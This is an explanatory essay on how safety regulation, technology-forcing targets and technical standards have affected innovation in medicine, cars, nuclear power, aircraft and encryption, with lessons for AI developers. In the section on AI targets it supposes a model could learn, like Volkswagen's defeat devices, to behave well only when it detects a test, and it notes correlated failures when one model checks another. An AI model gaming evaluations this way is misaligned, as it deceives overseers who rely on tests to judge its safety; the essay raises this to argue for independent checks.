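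American drug development fell after 1962, and so did Peltzman's estimate of initial demand for each new drug. He attributed the drop in demand to the new limits on what manufacturers could say. The evidence that testing increases demand is stronger for stents. In Grennan and Town's model, the European market would shrink considerably without any testing, because doctors would avoid products they couldn't judge. But Americans already had safety review before 1962, and European stent makers already did some testing. Some testing may well create a market, even though testing beyond that level reduces the number of products.

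*Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021) examines new cases rather than recalculating the effect of the 1962 law. One is a 2017 US law that made it easier to bring generic drugs, cheaper copies of existing ones, to market. More manufacturers entered and prices fell. Mulligan's model implies that this discourages innovation, since inventors can expect competition from copies, but that consumers gain more from lower prices than they lose from reduced innovation. He also found that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. This is strong evidence that delay can do great harm in an emergency, but weaker evidence about ordinary drugs, because few are needed so urgently.

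### What this means for a race between AI developers

If AI resembles medical devices, lighter review would bring in more competitors. Most of them would probably be followers and developers of specialised products, since a device approval costs little compared with a frontier data centre. Mulligan finds that easier entry for imitators can speed up diffusion but weaken the reward for invention. Someone who wants to slow frontier development could therefore favour strict review of the most capable new models and easy approval for copies of older ones.

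Unclear requirements would affect the leader most. If a developer with a six-month lead submits the first model of a new kind, and its review takes 7.2 months longer than its rivals' reviews, as with the devices Stern studied, it loses the whole lead. Developers might then be less eager to be first, which would ease some of the pressure to race. But this is a poor way to slow down, because the extra months come from confusion over the paperwork and may not produce any more information about the model's safety. A developer that has lost its lead also has less time for its own tests. A regulator that wants a delay to improve safety would do better to publish its criteria first and set the length of testing openly. Proposals for approving AI models before release would face the problem of unclear requirements from the first application.

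Rogers's findings on safety give little support for light review of frontier AI. The devices he studied were mature, and regulators had chosen them for lighter review because they seemed to need less oversight. Chatbots based on large language models have been in wide use for only about four years, and new models still fail in ways their developers did not expect. Liability may not make up for lighter review, since the damage from a very serious AI accident could exceed the assets of even the largest developer, making it as judgment-proof as a small device maker.

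His findings on innovation also need careful interpretation because they concern better versions of known products. They show how much review can slow improvement and market entry, but not whether it would have prevented the original invention. The case for testing young products comes mainly from stents. Stent trials measured what doctors wanted to know, such as how often a patient needed a second operation on the same artery, which is much easier to measure than the risk of losing control of an AI model.

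## Do strict safety and pollution targets force new technology or block it? Evidence from cars, nuclear power and aircraft

Medical regulators ask whether a finished product is good enough to sell. Lawmakers sometimes go further and demand a result that no existing product can achieve, hoping producers will invent a way to achieve it. This is called *technology forcing*. It worked for car exhausts, where American limits made carmakers mass-produce a device they had said would not be ready in time. But safety rules helped make American nuclear reactors so expensive that utilities almost stopped ordering them. The strictness of the rules mattered less than whether regulators could measure the result and whether producers knew the requirements before they started building.

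### How a pollution target produced the catalytic converter

In 1957, researchers working for a joint committee of American carmakers reported that the most promising way to clean car exhaust was the catalytic converter, a canister in which hot exhaust gases react on a metal such as platinum and turn into harmless ones. *Case Study of the Innovation Process* (Dexter, 1979), a history written for the US transport department, describes how slowly the industry followed this up. The converter had real engineering problems, including heat, size and the lead in petrol, which ruined the catalyst. There was also little money in solving them. *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile* (Johnson) recounts that the president of the American society of automotive engineers wrote in 1970 that individual buyers would not choose to pay more for a cleaner car, so government had to shape the market.

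Carmakers' statements about what was possible also depended on whether other companies could do it. In March 1964 they told California that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 model year. State law would make controls compulsory once the state had certified practical devices, and in June it certified four, three of them converters made by outside suppliers. In August the carmakers said they could fit their own devices, none of them converters, for the 1966 model year.

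The Clean Air Act amendments of 1970 set much harder targets. These performance standards, set in grams per mile, required a 90% cut in hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide by 1975 and in nitrogen oxides by 1976. Lee Iacocca and other car executives warned that the requirement "could prevent continued production of automobiles" (quoted in Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2007, *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation*).

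The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could postpone the 1975 deadline by one year if carmakers had tried in good faith and the technology was still not available. Five companies applied in 1972, and the agency's head, William Ruckelshaus, refused them all. A federal court sent the case back to him. It reasoned that wrongly refusing a delay would do more harm than wrongly granting one, because a halt in car production would damage the whole economy. The same argument would favour delay in almost any large industry, so a threat to close one for missing a deadline is hard to believe.

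Ruckelshaus responded with a smaller threat that he could carry out. In April 1973, his *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (U.S. Senate, 1973) granted the extra year but set interim limits. In California, which bought about 10% of new American cars, the limits were strict enough to require converters on every passenger car. Carmakers would learn to mass-produce converters for that market, and if production failed, most of the industry could carry on.

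| Pollutant (grams per mile) | Car with no controls | Interim limit for 1975, outside California | 1970 target | Target's original year | What happened to the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 8.7 | 1.5 | 0.41 | 1975 | Postponed to 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 87 | 15 | 3.4 | 1975 | Postponed to 1981 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 3.5 | 3.1 | 0.4 | 1976 | Relaxed to 1.0, from 1981 |

The deadlines slipped by five years or more, but even the interim limits allowed only about half as much hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide as the 1974 limits. For the 1975 model year, General Motors put converters on all its cars, Chrysler on 75% and Ford on 70%. *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act* notes that the EPA introduced rules in 1974 requiring unleaded petrol for cars with converters. The rules made this use of converters possible.

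By then the carmakers no longer agreed with one another. When Ford and Chrysler asked Congress in 1973 to freeze the limits, General Motors testified that converters were ready and would save enough fuel to pay for themselves. By one estimate it had spent about $215 million developing them, and a freeze would have wasted much of that investment. Suppliers also had an interest in strict limits. Engelhard, a catalyst maker, publicly contradicted the carmakers about what was feasible. It told the EPA that Chrysler had dropped it as a supplier in revenge, which Chrysler denied. Such testimony was valuable because there was an "information vacuum". Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* attributes this to a legal settlement that had barred carmakers from sharing emissions research since 1969.

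Nitrogen oxides were harder to remove. A three-way converter can remove all three pollutants, but only if the engine burns about 14.5 parts of air to one of fuel, so the car needs an oxygen sensor and a small computer to keep adjusting the mixture. Early in 1975 a General Motors vice president called the device "a theoretical possibility". In June 1976 California announced that Volvos fitted with one had emitted 0.17 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile in tests, less than half the original limit, and used less fuel than the Volvos sold in other states. Volvo, the first company to ask for a delay, had met every target in the 1970 law about one model year late. In a 2016 essay for Equitable Growth, a Washington research centre, Johnson traces computer-controlled engines back to this work.

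However, the target also discouraged another promising technology. Chrysler was developing a "lean-burn" engine, which saved fuel by mixing it with more air and needed no converter. The engine could not by itself meet the tighter nitrogen oxide limits, and Chrysler cut its planned 1976 production from 200,000 vehicles to 65,000. Even a performance standard favours some methods, because it rewards only the results that the regulator chooses to measure.

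### Did stricter limits cause more invention?

Lee and colleagues collected 2,098 US patents on car emission controls that firms applied for between 1970 and 1998. They measured strictness by the estimated cost per car of the equipment needed to comply. In simplified form, their model was:

expected patents = exp(*a*<sub>T</sub> + *b*<sub>T</sub>*C* + other factors)

Here *C* is the compliance cost in the previous year or years, and the subscript *T* means that *a* and *b* can differ across seven periods. A positive *b* means that firms patented more when compliance cost more. *b* was positive and significant in 1970–73 and 1990–93, just after Congress passed its two most demanding laws, and was larger in the first period. In 1978–81, after Congress had postponed the targets, *b* was weakly negative. The pattern held for both carmakers and their suppliers, and patents on cars in general did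 not explain it.

The estimate for the early 1970s rests on very little information, because the researchers assumed that equipment costs were constant from 1970 to 1972. The timing of the patents is better evidence. Patents rose sharply after the 1970 law, fell from the middle of the decade as deadlines slipped, and stayed below fifty a year until the late 1980s, when California was preparing new limits. There was no comparison group of carmakers free of the rules, but it is hard to think of another cause that would rise and fall on those dates.

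These patents all concern emission control, and Lee and colleagues say they do not know whether the research took resources away from other programmes.

A strict mandate is not enough by itself to force new technology. The US transport department mandated airbags in 1969, but they did not become compulsory for nearly twenty years. In *Experiments in technology forcing*, Gerard and Lave (2007) compare the airbag with the catalytic converter. They argue that the airbag was no more complex or costly, and that the outcomes differed because of politics and the way regulators carried out the two policies.

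California's 1990 programme set two kinds of target, with different results. The first limited the average emissions of the cars each carmaker sold, and carmakers cut emissions from petrol cars to near zero, which neither they nor the regulators had expected. The second required 2% of large carmakers' sales to be zero-emission cars by 1998, rising to 10% in 2003, and only battery cars could then qualify. By 2000 the regulator's estimate of the extra cost per car had risen from $1,350 to about $20,000. It had to rewrite the mandate four times. The National Academies' *Light-Duty-Vehicle Emissions Standards*, which tells this history, judged in the mid-2000s that the mandate had failed. Electric cars have since spread widely, using lithium-ion batteries that manufacturers first sold for portable electronics. The regulator had chosen the right technology, but the mandate was unworkable because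 its deadlines came a decade or two too early.

Companies under a strict target tend to exaggerate its cost. Hwang and Peak (2006), writing for an environmental campaign group, found that the car industry had overestimated the cost of pollution rules by a factor of two to ten, and that regulators had also overestimated it, but by much less. For the battery mandate, however, the regulator's first estimate was far too low.

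### Why American reactors became so expensive

Engineers usually expect a product to become cheaper as they build more of it. Official guidelines for new reactor designs assume that costs fall by about 6% each time total capacity doubles. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, examined 107 American plants and found that costs rose by about 115% with each doubling. Repeating a standard design did not help either, as the first plant was the cheapest in three of the four designs studied.

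They found that 72% of the cost increase from 1976 to 1987 came from indirect costs, such as engineering services, supervision and temporary buildings, even though the reactor was the same model. They did not calculate how much of this was due to safety rules. The government database they used lists several causes, including rapid growth in regulations, the owners' reactions to them, repeated redesign, and low morale among workers.

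The direct construction cost of the containment building, the steel and concrete shell that keeps radioactive material in after an accident, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. Researchers attribute roughly 30% of the increase to safety inspectors and quality checks that interrupted the work, another 30% to research and redesign, and the remaining 40% or so to falling productivity on site that no rule had directly required. In one survey, workers were idle or unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, often because they were waiting for tools and materials or crews got in each other's way.

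The 30% covers only one building, which made up 3 to 4% of a plant's total cost in 1976 and 1987, though people often quote it as regulation's share of nuclear costs. The redesign included a steel shell five times as thick, part of a system that cools the reactor in an emergency without relying on operators. Safety was one reason for the thicker shell, but the researchers could not separate it from the others, so the 30% may be too low even for this building.

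#### The price of changing the rules midway

American nuclear rules were changing quickly while most of these plants were being built. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) describes how utilities, the Atomic Energy Commission and a congressional committee jointly controlled nuclear policy until civil society groups and ambitious politicians broke up the arrangement in the 1970s. Scrutiny then became much stricter, and the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 increased it further.

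An invented example shows why the date of a new rule can matter more than its content. Suppose a utility is building a $5 billion plant, and regulators decide that its pipes need stronger supports. At the design stage, the supports would have cost $100 million. But the utility has already spent $3 billion, and on top of the $100 million it must tear out and replace $300 million of finished work. The plant also opens a year late, which at 10% interest adds another $300 million on the money already spent. The supports now cost $700 million, seven times as much, and the plant is no safer than if they had been in the original design.

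Both extra costs appear in the American record. The government database lists "constantly changing designs in response to new requirements" as a cause of some of the rework. Interest made up about 35% of the total cost of plants started in the mid-1960s and about 65% for those started a decade later. General interest rates had also risen, so delay was not the only cause of the increase.

None of these studies estimated the cost of strict rules separately from the cost of changing rules. The best indirect evidence comes from other countries. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, gathered costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all reactors built worldwide. They found that cost trends differed greatly by country and period, and that costs in South Korea fell. They did not calculate how much of any increase was due to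 safety rules, but their data suggest that reactors do not have to become more expensive.

South Korea is a useful comparison because it adapted its standard reactors from an American design. A single state-controlled utility ordered them in series from much the same group of companies, so each project could start with a settled design and experienced builders. The country now has 26 operating reactors, which supply about a third of its electricity, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in South Korea*.

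The comparison has weaknesses. Eash-Gates and colleagues point out that people outside the industry have checked hardly any of the South Korean cost data. In *A Reply to "Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors"*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler objected that including early demonstration reactors, along with other choices in the study, hid the true cost of construction. In 2012 and 2013, South Korean investigators discovered that suppliers had forged safety certificates for thousands of reactor parts, so some of the savings may have come from weak enforcement. South Korea's short construction times are easier to verify. They fit the idea that a stable design and stable rules save money, but they don't prove that rules as strict as the American ones would have been cheap to follow.

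### Aircraft: safer airliners and old designs

Before a company can sell a new model of aircraft in the United States, it needs a *type certificate* from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). To get one, it has to show through analysis, ground tests and test flights that the design meets the agency's airworthiness standards. The design normally has to meet the rules in force on the day the company applied, and the application stays valid for five years for an airliner and three for a smaller aircraft. Aircraft makers therefore largely avoid the problem that American reactor builders had, when safety rules changed during construction.

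Airliner certification also has to cover accidents too rare to observe in testing. Regulators usually require that a failure that would destroy the aircraft occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. No test programme could confirm that directly, so engineers calculate it from component failure rates. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in ten billion.

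Flying has become far safer under this system. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, and a co-author calculated that a passenger's risk of being killed fell from about one in 350,000 per boarding in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22, a fall of about 97%. Over roughly the same period, annual passenger numbers grew from about 300 million to more than 4 billion. Better engines, pilot training, air traffic control and accident investigation all contributed, so certification does not explain all of the improvement. But strict approval did not prevent the industry from growing, and few people would board an aircraft with the accident rates of the early airlines.

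Small private aircraft did much worse. American manufacturers delivered almost 18,000 of them in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994. They mainly blamed lawsuits, and Congress limited their liability that year. Certification was a further burden, because its cost is largely fixed and the companies sold so few aircraft. A type certificate doesn't expire, so companies could avoid that cost by continuing to build old designs. The Cessna 172, certified in 1955, is still in production.

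The FAA's rules for small aircraft were mostly design standards, and pilots' groups argued that these kept new safety equipment out of the cockpit. In 2013 Congress told the agency to change them. The FAA's *Revision of Airworthiness Standards for Normal, Utility, Acrobatic, and Commuter Category Airplanes* (2016) replaced them with performance standards for aircraft with up to 19 seats. A committee of ASTM International, a private standards body, now writes detailed methods of meeting the rules, and the FAA decides which to accept, according to the agency's *Accepted Means of Compliance; Airworthiness Standards* (2022).

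There is little evidence yet on whether the change worked. GAO's *Aviation Certification* (2020), an audit for Congress, found that the first reviews under the new rules had run into delays and that FAA staff needed more information about the new approach. The FAA also had no measures of the rules' effect, so it couldn't tell whether they had improved safety or encouraged new designs. Under performance standards, reviewers have to judge unfamiliar methods, which takes time at first.

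Relying on old certificates can also cause safety problems in airliners. Boeing developed the 737 MAX as an amendment to a design the FAA first certified in 1967, which was quicker and cheaper than certifying a new aircraft. Two 737 MAXs crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people, after automatic software that relied on a single sensor pushed the nose down. Investigators criticised how the FAA handled changes to existing designs and delegated checks to the manufacturer. GAO's *Aircraft Certification* (2022) reports that European regulators also rely on manufacturers, but review some elements of their work that the FAA does not. If new designs face much heavier scrutiny than modified ones, companies will present as many designs as they can as modifications.

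### Can a rule pay for itself?

The Porter hypothesis has three versions. The *weak* version is that well-designed environmental rules lead firms to invent more ways of reducing pollution. The *narrow* version is that flexible rules, such as performance standards, do this better than design standards. The *strong* version is that the inventions save or earn firms more than the rules cost them, so regulated firms become more competitive.

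The strong version of the Porter hypothesis holds only if firms overlook profitable improvements until a rule makes them look. Porter and van der Linde argued that this is common because managers have limited time and information. A strict rule can also improve technology by creating a market for equipment. More suppliers enter that market, and the equipment becomes better and cheaper, as happened with catalysts.

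The converter is good evidence for the weak version but offers much less support for the strong one. The EPA estimated that equipment for the 90% cuts added about $746 to the cost of each car. The fuel savings from the new converters came largely from removing earlier pollution controls that had made engines less efficient. Lee, Veloso and Hounshell's published study, *Linking induced technological change, and environmental regulation* (2011), found that the rules made American firms more innovative than their foreign rivals only temporarily. Some of the best early solutions came from Swedish and Japanese carmakers.

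Reviews of the wider research reach a similar conclusion. In 2017, Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato found that environmental rules lead to cleaner technology and do little harm to competitiveness, but that the benefits to regulated firms do not seem large enough to outweigh the costs. In 2018, Mark Cohen and Adeline Tubb combined more than 2,000 estimates from 103 publications on productivity and competitiveness. The most common result was no significant effect, and positive effects were more likely for whole countries or regions than for individual firms. The newer findings in Abdul-Rahman and Nafizah's 2025 review also mostly support the weak version.

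Some critics doubt that even the small effects on competitiveness mean much. According to Lee and colleagues, Karen Palmer and co-authors argued that compliance was such a small part of most firms' costs that it could hardly have shown up in trade figures either way. So a very costly rule might do more damage than past studies suggest.

So a government that wants more of a particular kind of safety research can probably get it by setting a target, but it should not promise companies that the target will make them richer.

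### Could a target redirect an AI race?

Once every carmaker had to meet the same exhaust limits, the one that met them most cheaply had an advantage. Carmakers competed as hard as before, but put some of that effort into reducing pollution. A common rule could similarly lead AI developers to compete partly on safety. It might also divide them, as the Clean Air Act divided the carmakers, because a developer that had already invested in meeting the target would want the target kept. Independent safety companies could tell regulators that a target is achievable when developers say it isn't, as Engelhard did with the exhaust limits.

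Car pollution targets depended on a number that anyone with the right instrument could measure at the tailpipe. Tests of whether an AI model helps with weapons or cyberattacks could supply such a number, but there is no equivalent measure for the risk of losing control of a model. Developers also cannot estimate the risk of rare disasters as aircraft engineers do, by combining the failure rates of parts, because nobody has reliable failure rates for the parts of an AI model. Backup systems also help less in AI than in aircraft. If a company uses one copy of a model to check another, both may make the same mistake, so multiplying their failure rates would greatly underestimate the risk that both fail.

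Measurable targets also encourage cheating. Srinivasan notes in a research paper on car regulation that Volkswagen installed devices to pass emissions tests. Its diesel cars detected when they were being tested and ran cleanly only then. An AI model might learn to do something similar without its developer telling it to, if training rewards it for behaving well in situations that look like tests. Regulators caught Volkswagen after independent researchers measured its cars' emissions on the road, and an AI target would need similar checks on models in ordinary use.

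The nuclear record suggests that regulators should be careful about when new requirements take effect. AI changes so fast that they will want to revise their rules often, but a developer that has to restart a large training run halfway through loses money and time without necessarily making the model safer. Car limits applied to a stated model year, and AI rules could similarly apply to models whose training begins after a certain date, with an exception for urgent dangers. Exempting earlier models would reduce protection only slightly if a new generation arrives every six months, whereas a reactor takes many years to build and an exempted one would then run for decades.

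Unstable rules helped stop the building of new reactors in the United States, which someone who wants to slow frontier AI might see as a success. But much of the extra cost came from rework, idle crews and interest. A similar slowdown in AI would use up resources that developers could otherwise spend on making their models safer, and give every developer a strong reason to finish training before the next rule arrived.

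## Do shared technical standards help new technology spread?

Governments imposed the rules on car exhausts, reactors and aircraft, but committees of experts, many from competing companies, write most technical standards at bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Firms then choose whether to adopt them. These standards seem to help new technology spread, especially technology that has to work with other products. The evidence that they speed up invention is weaker, and some evidence suggests that they make companies less willing to look for a replacement.

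Firms say that standards both help and constrain them. About half of the companies in a British survey used standards as a source of information for innovation, according to a review by the economist Knut Blind for ISO. The economist Peter Swann found that companies that learned from standards were also more likely to complain that standards and regulations constrained them. Firms that don't use standards will rarely notice their restrictions, so the complaints may partly reflect how much firms use them.

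### When standards work better than regulation

Blind, Petersen and Riillo (2017), in *The impact of standards and regulation on innovation in uncertain markets*, used German companies' answers to a regular European innovation survey to study *innovation efficiency*, which is how much innovation a firm gets for what it spends. If two firms each earn $10 million a year from new products, but one spent $2 million developing them and the other spent $4 million, the first firm is twice as efficient.

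| Market | Firms affected by formal standards | Firms affected by regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | Higher efficiency | Lower efficiency |
| Settled | Lower efficiency | Higher efficiency |

The three economists explain the reversal by who knows most about the technology and who has most influence over its standards. When a technology is changing quickly, regulators know much less about it than the engineers on a standards committee, so they are more likely to require the wrong thing. Once the technology has settled, regulators can catch up. By then, established firms may dominate the committees and write standards that suit their own products or raise their rivals' costs.

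In *The role of the quality infrastructure within socio-technical transformations*, Blind (2023) later described the result for stable markets more cautiously, writing that regulation had fewer negative implications than standards. The safer conclusion is therefore that regulation did less harm than standards in these markets, not that it helped.

AI is an uncertain market, so the German result supports standards that developers help to write. But innovation efficiency leaves out harm to other people, so if a regulation prevents accidents and adds to development costs, the measure records only the costs. Engineers may also know far more than regulators about how their product works but have little reason to care about the people it could hurt.

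### International and national standards

Suppose a company must pay $1 million to show that its product meets a country's standard. If ten countries have different standards, it pays $10 million and may have to make ten versions. If all ten accept one international standard, it pays $1 million. Being able to sell one version in all ten countries should also make research more worthwhile.

*The interplay between innovation, standards and regulation in a globalising economy* (Blind and Münch, 2024) looks for this pattern in 26 high-income countries from 1998 to 2018. It compares changes in each country's stock of standards with changes in its research spending and international patent applications at five-year intervals. It also uses an index from 0 to 6 of how much regulation restricts competition.

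| Change within a country | Research spending | International patent applications |
|---|---|---|
| 10% more international standards | Up about 0.01 percentage points of GDP | Up 3.5% |
| 10% more national standards | No clear link | Down 4.1% |
| One point more regulation | No clear link | Down about a third the following year |

The link between international standards and research spending is small. The median country's stock of these standards grew by 31%, which would correspond to about 1.5% more research spending. Blind and Münch report that the link almost vanished a year later, but nearly all the coefficients in that set of results are about a hundredth of their earlier size, which suggests that only the units changed.

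This correlation is some evidence against the idea that international standards usually make countries do much less research. It cannot show that the standards caused the increase, and Blind and Münch do not claim that it does. The increase in research could instead have led to more standards, since Blind's review for ISO cites evidence that more innovative countries take a larger part in writing them. Something else could also have raised both. For example, five of the 26 countries joined the European Union in 2004, which changed their trade, laws and research funding at about the same time. Comparing each country with its own past removes the effect of permanent differences between countries, such as geography, but not the effect of changes like these.

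The results for patents are also fragile. Without Finland or Japan in the sample, the link with national standards is no longer statistically significant. Neither kind of standard has a significant link with patents unless the equation includes the other. Blind and Münch also counted European standards as national for EU members but as international for everyone else. A "national" standard in Germany may therefore apply across the EU, which makes it harder to argue that these standards divide markets.

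It is puzzling that patents rose when countries deregulated but research spending did not. Blind and Münch suspect, but could not test, that established firms newly exposed to competition took out patents to block rivals. Rogers's study of medical devices gives some reason to doubt this. Other inventors more often cited the patents that followed lighter review, which would be surprising if firms had filed them only to block rivals. But Agnoli and Bonev (2019), who estimated what firms would have patented without standardisation, found that standardisation increased later patenting without improving the quality of the patents.

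All these studies count standards of every kind, including those for screw threads and paper sizes, so they offer little guidance on how a safety standard would affect research.

### From invention to wide use

Ortt and Egyedi studied diffusion more directly in *Do pre-existing standards and regulations hamper or stimulate the development and diffusion*. They collected the histories of 50 radically new products, from the telegraph and dynamite to Bluetooth and Viagra, and dated each one's invention, first sale and start of large-scale production. The first interval averaged about 12.5 years and the second 7.5. Two experts then judged how many useful standards and regulations already existed when each product arrived.

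Products with more existing standards and regulations took less time to get from first sale to wide use. The correlation was 0.30, so differences in standards and regulations could account for about 9% of the variation in time. The correlation was 0.51 for the 23 products that depended most on networks or other equipment, and close to zero for the other 27, mostly materials and medicines. Existing standards had no clear relation to the time between invention and first sale.

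Text messaging shows how shared standards can help a new technology spread. Engineers sent the messages over a channel that telephone networks already used to control traffic, so nobody had to build a new network. Plasma screens, by contrast, had few standards to build on and took 30 years to get from first sale to large-scale production.

Mobile telephony went straight into large-scale use when it went on sale in 1983, 21 years after engineers first demonstrated it. Ortt and Egyedi attribute much of the wait to AT&T, which had little reason to compete with its own landlines, and to the US communications regulator, which was slow to allocate radio frequencies. Some observers thought the regulator alone had delayed the technology by as much as ten years. A technology can therefore benefit from common standards and still be delayed by a slow regulator. The study's main measure combines standards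 with regulations, so it can't show which helped.

The correlations may also reflect when the products were introduced. Recent products usually had more standards to build on than nineteenth-century products, and they may have spread faster anyway because of better transport, richer customers and larger companies. Ortt and Egyedi did not adjust for this. The difference between networked and stand-alone products is more convincing, because a general speeding-up should have affected both.

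Chatbots probably benefited in the same way as text messages, since they reached people through browsers, phones and internet connections that already followed common standards. In November 2024, Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect AI models to other software, and its rivals OpenAI and Google announced support for it within months. The protocol helps AI spread because a company can connect its database once and use it with several models. But it is a compatibility standard, and most safety standards don't help products work together.

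### How an open competition produced an encryption standard

Encryption is an exception, because a common method can make messages both safer and easier to exchange. The sender and receiver must use the same method, and outsiders must be unable to decrypt the messages without the key. The US government's standard method in the 1990s dated from 1977 and used short keys. In 1998 a campaign group built a machine that found a key in less than three days.

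The US standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had already begun looking for a replacement. In September 1997 it invited designs from anyone in the world. Each design had to work with keys of three specified lengths, and its inventors had to let everyone use it for free if it won. NIST accepted 15 designs in 1998 and published them all. Cryptographers then tried to break them, and the entrants had a particular interest in finding faults in one another's work. In 1999 NIST cut the list to five after comparing the designs' security and their speed on different kinds of computer. It chose a design by two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, in October 2000 and issued it as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in November 2001.

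Federal agencies had to use approved encryption, but most other users could choose. AES spread through banking, wireless networks and phones, and chipmakers later built instructions for it into their processors. It was free and well tested, and foreign buyers had less reason to suspect a hidden weakness because no American agency had designed it. By contrast, cryptographers suspected that the US National Security Agency had built a secret weakness into a method for generating random numbers that NIST standardised in 2006. In 2013, after leaked documents strengthened that suspicion, NIST advised against using the method.

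NIST later commissioned *The Economic Impacts of the Advanced Encryption Standard, 1996–2017* (Leech, Ferris and Scott, 2018), which estimated that AES had benefited the US economy by about $250 billion. The researchers asked organisations that made or used encryption what costs they would have faced without the programme, compared the savings with the programme's cost, and scaled up the answers to the whole economy.

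The estimate of the national benefit depends heavily on whether the firms that replied are typical. Suppose 100 firms report savings of $10 million each, or $1 billion in total. If 25,000 firms saved the same amount each, the national benefit would be $250 billion. If the firms that replied saved twice as much as the rest, the true figure would be only a little over half that.

It is also hard to say what would have happened without AES. Respondents had to imagine two decades of a different history, and other good methods already existed, including some that lost to AES in the competition. The industry might have settled on one of these within a few years, in which case NIST deserves credit for bringing about a common standard sooner and with less confusion, but not for all the later uses of encryption. An agency that commissions a study of its own programme also has a reason to want a large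 estimate. AES was very probably worth many times what it cost, but the $250 billion figure is too uncertain to use as a forecast for any other standard.

### Why spreading a technology can weaken the reward for the next one

After 2001, the inventor of a slightly better general-purpose encryption method would have struggled to find customers. *Competing engines of growth* (Acemoglu, Gancia and Zilibotti, 2012) presents an economic model of a related problem. In the model, only skilled workers can make a new product at first. Other firms can then pay to simplify it so that unskilled workers can make it too, which the paper calls standardisation. The product becomes cheaper and more widely available, but its inventor loses the profit.

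In simplified form, the value of an invention to its inventor is

*V* = *π* ÷ (*r* + *m*)

where *π* is the yearly profit, *r* is the interest rate and *m* is the yearly rate at which new products become standardised. With a profit of $100 million and an interest rate of 10%, an invention that nobody ever standardises is worth $1 billion. If *m* is 10%, the value falls to $500 million, and if *m* is 40%, it falls to $200 million.

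Standardisation also frees skilled workers to make newer products. If the number of products grows at a rate *g* and products are standardised at a rate *m*, the share that still needs skilled workers settles at *g* ÷ (*g* + *m*). With growth of 5% a year, that share is half when *m* is 5% and a fifth when *m* is 20%. Each new product can then draw on more skilled workers, which raises its profit, *π*. When standardisation is slow, speeding it up increases growth, because the extra workers have a larger effect than the shorter period of profit. Beyond a certain point, the loss of profit has the larger effect and growth falls.

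The model covers the simplification of products, not written standards, and it does not show which side of the turning point an industry is on. Foucart and Li's *Role of Technology Standards in Product Innovation* provides some evidence about written standards. Among British manufacturers from 2006 to 2012, technology standards were associated with more small improvements but weaker incentives for radical innovation. One reason may be that a standard works like insurance. A company whose risky project fails can fall back on the standard solution, so the project has less to gain over using that solution from the start.

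For AI, the effect depends on which knowledge developers share. They earn their profits mainly from what their models can do, so a leader would lose little profit by publishing its safety tests, but much more by publishing its training methods. Shared tests could even speed up frontier progress a little if skilled researchers who no longer had to invent their own went back to improving models. Some safety research also improves products directly, and sharing it would cost the leader more than sharing tests.

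### What this predicts for AI tests and management standards

Shared AI tests already exist. In 2024 the British government's AI safety institute released Inspect, free software for testing models. It lets small developers run much the same kinds of tests as large ones. Large developers can already afford their own tests, but they may benefit from results that outsiders can compare.

Tests, however, are harder to standardise than encryption. A good encryption method stays secure when everyone knows how it works, and publishing it helps people find mistakes. If everyone knows the questions in an AI test, developers can train on them, deliberately or by accident, and a good score then means much less. A common test might therefore need a public procedure but secret questions, kept by somebody all the developers trust. AES also took more than four years to go from the invitation to the final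 standard, which is long enough for about eight generations of models if a new one arrives every six months.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international process standard for organisations that develop or use AI. It requires them to set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit themselves and keep improving. An outside body can certify that they do so. But the standard does not set a level of danger above which a developer must stop, so two companies could both be certified while accepting very different risks.

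Older management standards are the best guide to the likely effects of an AI management standard. Blind's review for ISO reports that almost half of the studies of ISO 9001, the quality management standard, found no effect on product innovation. Some found that new products took longer to reach the market, perhaps because certification used up research money. Companies that sought certification under ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, tended to be successful product innovators, but nobody has shown that the standard caused their success.

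Abdul-Rahman and Ozusaglam describe two studies of quality certificates. One found that certification in the American paint and photography industries was associated with more incremental innovation but not with more radical innovation. The other found that, across 50 countries from 2003 to 2017, innovative organisations generally renewed their certificates, but radically innovative ones tended not to. A leading AI laboratory might similarly obtain a certificate to reassure customers and later decide that the paperwork hinders its work.

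Several large AI companies adopted ISO/IEC 42001 early. Amazon's cloud business announced its certification in November 2024, Anthropic followed in January 2025, and Microsoft obtained certification for its Copilot assistants later that year. Certificates usually last three years, so the first of these will need renewal from late 2027. In 2026, executives told the Council on Foreign Relations that buyers want independent assurance, which fits the fact that these early adopters all sell to businesses.

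These announcements are a poor measure of overall use, because companies that fail or never apply don't announce it. They also don't show that any company changed how it trains models. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* found in 2026 that frontier developers still made limited use of risk management methods from older industries, although some had held certificates for more than a year. ISO/IEC 42001 will probably help AI spread among cautious buyers and have little effect on frontier progress, at least while no AI law requires it.

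### Shared methods help followers catch up

Suppose the leading AI developer spends eight weeks devising safety tests for a new kind of model and four weeks running them. A follower 26 weeks behind would have to do the same. If the leader publishes its tests, the follower needs only the four weeks to run them, and the gap between their releases shrinks from 26 weeks to 18.

A leading developer that shares its tests may lose some of its lead, so it has a reason to keep them to itself, even if it would like everyone's models to be safer. With a smaller lead, it may also feel less able to delay its next release for extra checks. A shared certificate can reduce the advantage of being well known, by letting a less familiar developer compete for contracts from customers who previously trusted only the best-known one.

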